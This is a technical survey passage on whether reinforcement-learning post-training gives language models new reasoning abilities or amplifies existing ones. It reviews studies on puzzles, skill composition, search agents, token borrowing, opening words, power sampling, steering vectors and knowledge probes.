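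Direct reinforcement learning also worked less well on the harder MATH problems, where adding mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain more than making the model four times larger. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models. Most pass@k evidence comes from small open models, and the leading laboratories publish too little for outsiders to repeat the test on the laboratories' own models.

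## Problems solved only after training

Several research groups have tested whether training can do more than make existing solutions more likely, using problems that a base model failed in 128 or even 1,024 attempts. Some of their trained models solved nearly all of these problems. GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, so in each case it matters where the first successes came from.

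### Puzzles that went from 0 to 100 per cent

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses an adaptation of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the model has to write a program that accepts some robots and rejects others. A "puller" removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different part of the factory depending on that colour. A "painter" adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions before.

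In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. In one failed attempt, the model sensibly planned to track how much of the sequence had appeared so far, but its program rejected every tape that began with red, even though the sequence could come later. The program also left out keywords that the language requires.

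The successful training run had three phases:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test tapes that the program handled correctly.
2. The reward then switched to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed.
3. The pass rate suddenly jumped, and further training brought it close to 100 per cent.

Researchers call this kind of sudden improvement after a long plateau grokking. The trained model solved all the HAS test puzzles.

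Neither reward was enough alone. With the pass-or-fail reward from the start, the model never started improving. With partial credit throughout, it stopped improving after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. But each step generated 768 programs (16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles), so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 35 correct programs in 450 steps.

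Partial credit therefore led the model to its first successes without showing it a solution. Easier puzzles could also do this if they were the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained the model on some basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master nearly all of the HAS family after training on pattern-matching puzzles, but its pass rate on HAS stayed low after training on puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits.

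Some puzzles remained unsolved. In the PREPEND family, the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape, although painters can add colours only at the end. Partial credit rose slightly, then levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

The base model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS test puzzles. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The failures across all 100 puzzles put the average rate below about one in 4,300. Training therefore made success at least 4,000 times more likely, but the experiment doesn't show whether the base model would have found a solution in a million attempts.

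### Learning to combine known skills

A model may know every step of a solution and still fail to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of text. Their model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, including in combinations it had not seen.

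The skill also extended to chains of more than two functions, which the model had not seen during reinforcement learning. It carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Since the model knew the functions before reinforcement learning, the training taught it a general way of chaining them.

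Qu's string experiments, described earlier, show when this kind of learning fails. Three small models could rotate a string and add three to its first digit, but could not combine the two operations. Reinforcement learning helped only Gemma, which had already solved a few of the training problems.

Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step when told exactly what to do. The weakest step sets the second score, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. If both scores are high, the model is in the amplification regime, and reinforcement learning makes its successes more frequent. A composition-limited model can perform the steps but rarely combines them. An acquisition-limited model lacks at least one of the steps.

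To test this, Qu gave copies of each model different preparation and then the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems, in per cent:

| Preparation | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 worked combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 worked combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
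| Both, then 300 worked combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

The first row is acquisition-limited, the third is composition-limited and the last is amplification. In the composition-limited case, a hundred worked combinations were enough for reinforcement learning to then raise the model's pass@64 by 30 points, so it solved many problems that it had previously failed in 64 attempts. With 300 combinations, the model could already solve most problems before reinforcement learning, and the gain was mainly in pass@1. The same algorithm can therefore appear to create ability or only bring out existing ability, depending on what the model can already do.

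The model in the second row was trained on the addition step only inside combinations. It used the step correctly in some complete solutions but failed almost every time when asked to do the addition alone. Testing skills in isolation can evidently miss skills that a model has. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether measuring the steps predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions does not.

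*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same need for examples in algebra problems where each part's result feeds into the next. After fine-tuning on two-part examples, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's performance on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model practised on two-function problems, where a lucky success is more likely than on a chain of three to five parts.

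Training models on separate skills has had mixed results in teaching them to combine those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, reinforcement learning on individual skills often raised accuracy above 69 per cent, but models still usually failed problems that needed two of those skills together. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training on six separate features, such as gravity and a moving container, their model wrote correct simulations for 60 to 70 per cent of problems in several new combinations of these features, up from almost none. They suggest that a programmer can often combine features by joining pieces of code, whereas combining mathematical skills may take a new idea.

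When the simulations required a very different approach, for example because the object had to follow a perfectly repeating path, the trained model still failed almost every time. *OMEGA* found the same for mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

The practical advice for developers is to include training on tasks that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that this also improved the individual skills, while training only on individual skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

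### Shortcuts that were not in the training data

Ordinary language models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely tell whether a strategy is new to a model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language has rules such as "replace dff with b", and the model's task is to reduce a long string to a single target letter. In the model's original training data, every step applied exactly one rule.

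The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, which was too short for harder problems if the model applied one rule at a time. The base model failed all 32 problems at the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

It did so by finding shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn ae into c and bc into a, the string bae takes two steps to become a, but the trained model learned to write a in one step. It also learned to apply two separate rules at once. These shortcuts overtook single-rule steps about 12,500 iterations into training, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had found.

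The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the first successes had to come from easier problems. In the training set, 60 per cent of problems were at the easiest level and the rest at the next two. The hardest two levels were not in the training set, so the model had to apply shortcuts it had learned on easier problems to them.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first but then levelled off. The fine-tuned model also tried plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules. If an attempt contains an invalid step but still ends in the right letter, fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the whole attempt, including the invalid step. GRPO compares the attempt with failed attempts at the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

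This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that was missing from a model's training data. However, the procedure's components were not new, and the base model's main obstacle was the length limit. The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After training with GRPO, the model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked on a type of circuit for which training had never required them.

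### Agents that search over several turns

An agent is a model that can use tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. More attempts don't always make up for too few rounds of tool use in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may need to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of tool use.

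They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents. They then tested it on 100 questions of each type, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. Mathematics, which was not part of the training, served as a control without search:

| Type of question | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
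| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do on the last type of question. The trained agent did slightly worse than the untrained one with one attempt, at 33.5 per cent against 36.3, but overtook it as attempts increased. Usually the trained model leads with one attempt and falls behind as attempts increase.

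But the evidence is five questions solved only after training and one solved only before it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22 per cent of the time. The mathematics results also show that three questions can change in each direction without any relevant training. This test is too small to settle whether the effect is real, though a larger one might confirm it.

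The comparison with fine-tuning on worked examples is more convincing. A model fine-tuned on expert searches for the same 200 training questions solved 73 of the dependent-search questions. The reinforcement learning model solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others. Fine-tuning also cut the variety of searches by about two-thirds. So in this setting, copying experts narrowed the agent more than learning from its own attempts did.

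Reinforcement learning didn't teach the agent to make longer chains of searches, since both the base and trained models stopped benefiting after two searches. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which training favours existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer.

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports a much larger difference. Its researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air to search biomedical papers and write reports. Each report's score depends on how many of the required facts it contains. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the base model.

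The researchers take this as evidence that the trained model solves problems the base model can't. However, the comparison uses the highest score among several reports, so the average can rise because a report covers more facts, even if no problem goes from unsolved to solved. The result is good evidence that the trained model is a better search agent, but weak evidence that it has new abilities.

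Sixteen attempts are also far too few to show that a base model can't do something. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of failing all 16, and at a success rate of 1 per cent the chance is 85 per cent. If a model fails all 16 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The same problem affects the paper's other main result, which concerns questions that ask for a person or thing meeting several conditions. Of the questions the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2 per cent at least once. The training set excluded these questions, so the improvement did not come from training on them. But the base model might have solved some of them if given another 16 attempts. If it solves a question 3 per cent of the time, it has a 61 per cent chance of failing all of the first 16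 attempts, and then a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. Running the base model again on the same questions would show how much of the 37.2 per cent is due to chance.

### How repeated rounds extend a model's reach

*KARL* trains a model in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new questions and attempts them, and training on those attempts produces the model for the next round. The average score on biomedical reports rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds. The mathematics of reweighting doesn't by itself show that each round gets better results than the last simply because it starts from a better model.

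Suppose each round multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After t rounds, the result is

p_t(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(t × r / β).

After t rounds, exact reweighting gives the same distribution as a single round with a penalty 1/t as strong, so it can't produce any output that the first model couldn't, however many rounds are run.

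Real training can enable a model to solve problems it failed in every earlier sample, because the number of samples is limited and one network handles every problem. If a problem has four steps and the model gets each right 10 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so 64 samples will almost certainly contain no success. A problem with only two of those steps succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 64 samples have a 47 per cent chance of including a success.

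Now suppose training on the shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 50 per cent. The model then solves the four-step problem in one of 16 attempts, so 64 samples contain an average of four successes. The first model would have needed an impractical number of samples to produce as many. Training on successes shifts the model's output distribution, and the next samples come from the shifted distribution.

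STaR learned to add longer numbers this way once it could add shorter ones, and the results on Manufactoria and the artificial language fit the same pattern. In each case, easier problems or partial credit let the model work up to harder problems. If no easier problem uses the same steps, progress can stop, as it did when the Manufactoria model practised with binary numbers.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Sun and colleagues, the gains came on tasks where the base model was weak, in particular two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. In Yang's test on competition mathematics, described earlier, ProRL-1.5B was well ahead of its base model with one attempt but slightly behind with 128. Long training may therefore enable a model to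 solve more problems in one area but slightly fewer in another.

### Changing what a model can reach

Li and Liu's distinction between eliciting and creating ability fits both kinds of result because it depends on what a model can produce within a practical budget. Whatever the training method, training creates an ability only if it brings new answers within that budget. Fine-tuning on solutions found by an elaborate search can therefore create ability, and reinforcement learning can only elicit it in some cases.

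A sudden jump in accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal training target makes a correct answer more likely than a wrong one if

(difference in reward) / β > ln( base probability of wrong answer / base probability of correct answer ).

Suppose the wrong answer starts out 10,000 times more likely than the correct one, and the correct answer's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.2, the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rise by a factor of about 150, and it remains rare. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the correct answer becomes about twice as likely as the wrong one. Halving the penalty can therefore turn almost certain failure into frequent success, though the target only reweights answers that the base model could already give.

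Li and Liu distinguish between rare answers that turn up with enough sampling and answers behind a "barrier", a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Getting past a barrier requires changing how the model finds answers, for example by rewarding partial progress, using a search that saves promising attempts, or adding tools that bring in new information.

The boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one depends on how many samples a developer can draw, because a series of unlikely steps is also an answer with a low probability. Judged by 128 attempts per puzzle, training created the ability to solve the HAS puzzles. But if the base model's true success rate on each puzzle was one in 10,000, a developer who could run 50,000 attempts would have solved each puzzle about five times before training, and would call the same training elicitation.

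## How small a change reproduces the gain

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability a model already has, a small change to the base model should produce much of the same improvement. Researchers have tried borrowing a few tokens from the trained model, fixing the first word of the answer, changing how the base model samples, and adding constant vectors to its activations. Some of these recover most of the gain, but some also need the trained model or a verifier, which makes it harder to tell where the ability came from.

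### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then tried to reproduce this gain by intervening while the base model wrote its answers.

The main intervention, RL-Replace, runs the base model and the trained model side by side. At every step, each model ranks the next tokens given the same text so far. If both rank the same token first, the program samples from the base model. If they disagree, it uses the trained model's top-ranked token. The models disagreed at about 4 per cent of positions.

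| Method | pass@1 (%) | Share of gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Answer starts with "Alright" | 13.2 | 34.7 |
| Same opening, then the base model's own favourite at disagreements | 14.7 | 50.9 |
| RL-Replace | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100 |

RL-Replace also recovered 87 to 107 per cent of the gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models. Where the two models disagree, RL-Replace both stops choosing tokens at random and switches to the trained model's choice. Stopping the randomness alone (third row of the table) added 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, while RL-Replace added 5.2, so most of the benefit after the opening came from the trained model's choice of token.

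*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions on text those versions had written. The next-token predictions were almost identical at more than 83 per cent of positions for one version and more than 98 per cent for the other. Where they differed, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, although one version also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions. In the reverse experiment, inserting a small number of the base model's tokens into a trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

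Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-Replace answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6 per cent were opening words or signs of second thoughts such as "Wait". The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But forcing the word wherever the base model started a new section after a formula cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent, so it apparently helps only when there is something to reconsider.

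RL-Replace also kept more variety than the trained model, which showed when each method had many attempts per problem. These results come from a separate run and are in per cent:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| RL-Replace | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappeared by 256 attempts, as in the earlier pass@k comparisons. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, with the trained model picked 92 per cent of the time, scored no better, at 61.5 per cent. The gain therefore came from mixing the models within an answer.

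At 256 attempts, RL-Replace's lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model is not. The comparison also doesn't adjust for computation. RL-Replace runs two models, and its answers are nearly twice as long as the base model's, so each attempt takes roughly four times as much computation. The base model gained nine points when its attempts doubled from 128 to 256, so it might catch up with the same amount of computation.

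### The first word

Every answer that RL-Replace produced began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, then letting it write the rest itself, recovered about 35 per cent of the gain. The exact share is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I" recovered only half as much, and the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs.

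Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found larger effects in other models. They searched for good openings without using any correct answers:

1. List the 20 two-token openings that the base model is most likely to write, averaged over 30 mathematics problems.
2. Sample 16 answers to each problem after each opening.
3. Discard openings that often lead to no final answer.
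4. Choose the opening after which the 16 answers agree most often.

For Olmo-3-7B, the opening found by the search was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, an opening with "Alright" raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent. Reinforcement learning makes the same openings more common. In the researchers' own training runs, the probability of the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

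The effect comes from the text the model trained on. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the artificially generated reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's pretraining data, so an answer that starts with it resembles one of those examples. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated that part of the training. The retrained model solved 37.2 per cent of MATH-500 when made to open with "Chicken". Given the same opening, a model trained on the unedited data tended to continue with chicken nuggets and solved 2.4 per cent.

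The word's position also matters. In another test, inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave 69 to 71 per cent accuracy, while inserting it at the third to sixth gave 23 to 30 per cent, which was worse than leaving it out. An early word can change an answer's length without changing its accuracy much. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut a small Qwen model's average GSM8K answer from about 1,600 tokens to 275, while accuracy fell only from 88.5 to 86.3 per cent.

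It is unclear why two tokens matched reinforcement learning in one study and one token recovered only a third of the gain in the other. Harder problems don't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3-14B with its opening also matched its trained version on AIME 2024. The studies used different models and training runs, and Wang and colleagues allowed answers almost four times as long.

The Olmo result is good evidence that reinforcement learning added little accuracy beyond what the base model could already reach. But the base model had trained on many examples of worked reasoning by then, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could have produced the ability without them.

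### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how the base model samples. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each answer with probability

p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible answers and α is greater than 1. They mostly used α = 4, which makes an answer that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. In the earlier example, X has a probability of 60 per cent and ten equally likely continuations, while Y has a probability of 40 per cent and one continuation. At a temperature of 1/4, the model starts with X 84 per cent of the time. Exact power sampling with α = 4 starts with Y more than 99 per cent of the time, because the one answer beginning with Y has a probability of 40 per cent, while each answer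 beginning with X has a probability of 6 per cent.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution without knowing that total:

1. Write the next 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, giving a new version y′ of the old text y.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, [p(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α × q(y′ | y)]), where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current text is y.
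4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1.

An average mathematics answer required about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The results were as follows, in per cent, with GRPO training on mathematics problems only:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
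| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen model and beat it on programming. However, lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points the Qwen model gained on MATH-500. The Phi comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

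Zhang and colleagues repeated power sampling and compared it with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a stronger baseline. Power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three models, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 13 points. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 9.6 to 13.8 per cent on the 2025 problems, but always choosing the most likely token did almost as well, at 13.3 per cent. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 20.0 to 16.7 per cent on the 2024 problems. Long answers were a particular problem, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent for the smaller model.

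Later work made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a speed-up of more than ten times and argues that the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning are largely latent in the base model. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones, and reports a speed-up of up to 17.6 times.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) showed that these programs do not sample from the power distribution at practical budgets. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 partial answers, the final answers shared only six distinct beginnings. A simpler program that kept the 4 likeliest of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens did about as well, scoring 70.0 per cent on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6 per cent for Power-SMC.

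Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4 per cent on MATH-500, slightly higher than with any other method they tried. Phi-3.5-mini did worse with this training than with Power-SMC, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, which have a high total probability because they contain few tokens. The earlier methods may have worked partly because they failed to match the power distribution. Milder sharpening, with α = 1.5, raised the instruction-tuned model's pass@k at large k, which suggests that it brought out correct solutions that ordinary sampling rarely finds.

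### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

ROAST computes its steering vector from right and wrong samples. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, instead let reinforcement learning find the vectors. They added one vector to the output of each layer, froze all the original weights, and trained only the vectors, using a reward for correct final answers. The table compares them with training all the weights, when the training and test problems came from the same dataset (accuracy in per cent):

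| Model | GSM8K: base | Vectors | All weights | MATH: base | Vectors | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors matched full training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and beat it for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH. In five of the other six cases they fell 5 to 7 points short, but they always recovered at least 80 per cent of the gain.

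Part of that gain probably came from formatting. The reward counted an answer only if the model put it in a box, and some base models scored near zero, which suggests they rarely did so. Du and colleagues tested this explanation in another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, to find which features reinforcement learning had strengthened. These mostly corresponded to line breaks, mathematical symbols and the edges of formulas. Adding them to the base model raised the share of answers with the required tag from 9 to 60 per cent, and the share that were both tagged and correct from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5. Accuracy changed only modestly when format was ignored. They also found features that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding those recovered little of the gain.

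Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, examined how trained vectors work. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors in all the layers raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3 to 42.9 per cent, while full training raised it to 43.8. They then trained a vector in one layer at a time. A vector in the last layer recovered about half of the gain, mainly by making the answer start with "To", which COMPASS also promoted. Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three-quarters of that vector's effect.

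A vector one layer earlier worked mostly through the final layer's MLP, without changing which earlier tokens the model attended to. It also made the model more likely to produce words that continue a solution, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in code.

Some of the improvement came from making the models' output less random. The 14.3 per cent baseline used ordinary sampling, and always choosing the most likely token raised it to 24.8 per cent without any training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same change raised accuracy from 11.7 to 21.5 per cent. Full training raised it to 26.4 per cent, so the change in sampling reproduced two-thirds of the gain.

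*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for models that generate images. Constant vectors fitted to imitate six models trained with reinforcement learning recovered 90.0 to 96.3 per cent of the gain in reward. Vectors trained directly with reinforcement learning on one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, reached about 104 per cent of the original gain, both for writing requested text in the picture and for a score that predicts human preferences.

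One constant vector can help with many different prompts because the rest of the network responds to it differently for each prompt. In the Stable Diffusion model, most of the effect passed through the attention from parts of the image to the words of the prompt. When Meral and colleagues used the unsteered version of those words in this attention step, only 20.5 per cent of the gain in rendering text remained.

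### Compact changes and existing ability

A change can be small and still be one that the base model would not have made. RL-Replace uses the trained model at every step, so it has access to everything the model learned in training. Similarly, a student might write much better proofs if a tutor corrected one word in 25, even though the rest of the words would still be the student's.

Four per cent is also a lot of tokens in a long answer. RL-Replace answers average 6,217 tokens, so each contains about 250 borrowed ones. The base model gives each borrowed token a probability of at most one half, because it prefers a different token at that point. Always writing the borrowed token adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the base model, which comes to more than 170 nats over 250 tokens. Keeping only correct answers to a problem that the base model solves 10 per cent of the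 time would add only 2.3 nats. Many of the borrowed tokens probably make no difference to the answer, but the experiment doesn't separate them from those that do.

The borrowed tokens also affect the text that follows. The base model's answers average 3,248 tokens, about half the length of RL-Replace's. An early replacement can lead the base model into a different line of reasoning, most of which it then writes itself. This shows that the base model can continue a good approach once started, but not that it would have chosen that approach.

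Counting trained parameters has a similar weakness. Sinii and colleagues (2025) work from the assumption that steering vectors can only strengthen features a network already has. A control experiment by Meral and colleagues shows why a high recovery rate doesn't establish this. They fitted vectors to models that had learned, by ordinary fine-tuning, to draw six fictional people whom the base model could not draw. The vectors still recovered 68 to 83 per cent of the improvement in likeness. Vectors trained for mathematics recovered 80 per cent or more, too similar a figure to rule out that some of the mathematical ability was new.

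Changes that rely only on the base model are better evidence, because they can't draw on anything the trained model learned. Wang and colleagues chose their openings without using correct answers, and these openings sometimes matched reinforcement learning. But on the AIME problems, neither power sampling nor a fixed opening came close to the trained model. The base model still solved as many of those problems as the trained model when both had 256 attempts, so this gap doesn't show that training created the missing ability. A base model may be able to produce a solution even if no simple rule makes it do so reliably.

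## Answers a model knows but never produces

A model can fail to produce an answer in hundreds of attempts and still hold information about it in its activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with simple facts, such as who wrote a book. Such questions need almost no reasoning, so a wrong answer usually means the model either lacks the fact or can't retrieve it.

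### Measuring knowledge by ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they collect candidate answers, pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the answer. Every comparison is between answers to the same question, so a scoring method can't rank answers well just by detecting which questions are easy, as some of the correctness probes described earlier may have done.

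The score can be external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model writes the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another is the probability that the model outputs "correct" when asked whether the answer is correct. A linear probe computes the internal score from the model's activations after the model has processed the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with the internal score than with any external one.

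One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave the candidates these scores:

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
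| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model wrote "BMW" about three-quarters of the time, but the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. Full knowledge in this sense requires only this ordering. The probe gave even its top answer a probability of 0.465, slightly less than an even chance of being right.

### What 1,000 samples missed

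The experiment used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model answered every question 1,000 times. Another language model checked the answers against a reference answer, which the researchers added to the candidates if the model had never produced it. They trained each probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each.

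For every model and type of question, the best external method was asking the model for a verdict, and the probe beat it. The probe's average K was 40 per cent higher in relative terms, as 0.7 is compared with 0.5. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

On 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. On 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. That share fell to 7.2 per cent when the count also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent.

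Gekhman and colleagues then used several scores to choose one answer from the samples. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Answer chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's favourite | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
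| Probe's favourite, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy by 12 per cent in relative terms. Adding the missing true answers would have brought a further 40 per cent, but that requires already having them. Even a perfect selector would reach at most 44.3 per cent accuracy, because it can choose only from the samples. For the other 56 per cent of questions, rejection-sampling fine-tuning would have no correct answers to keep. Sharpening also needs its target to appear among the samples.

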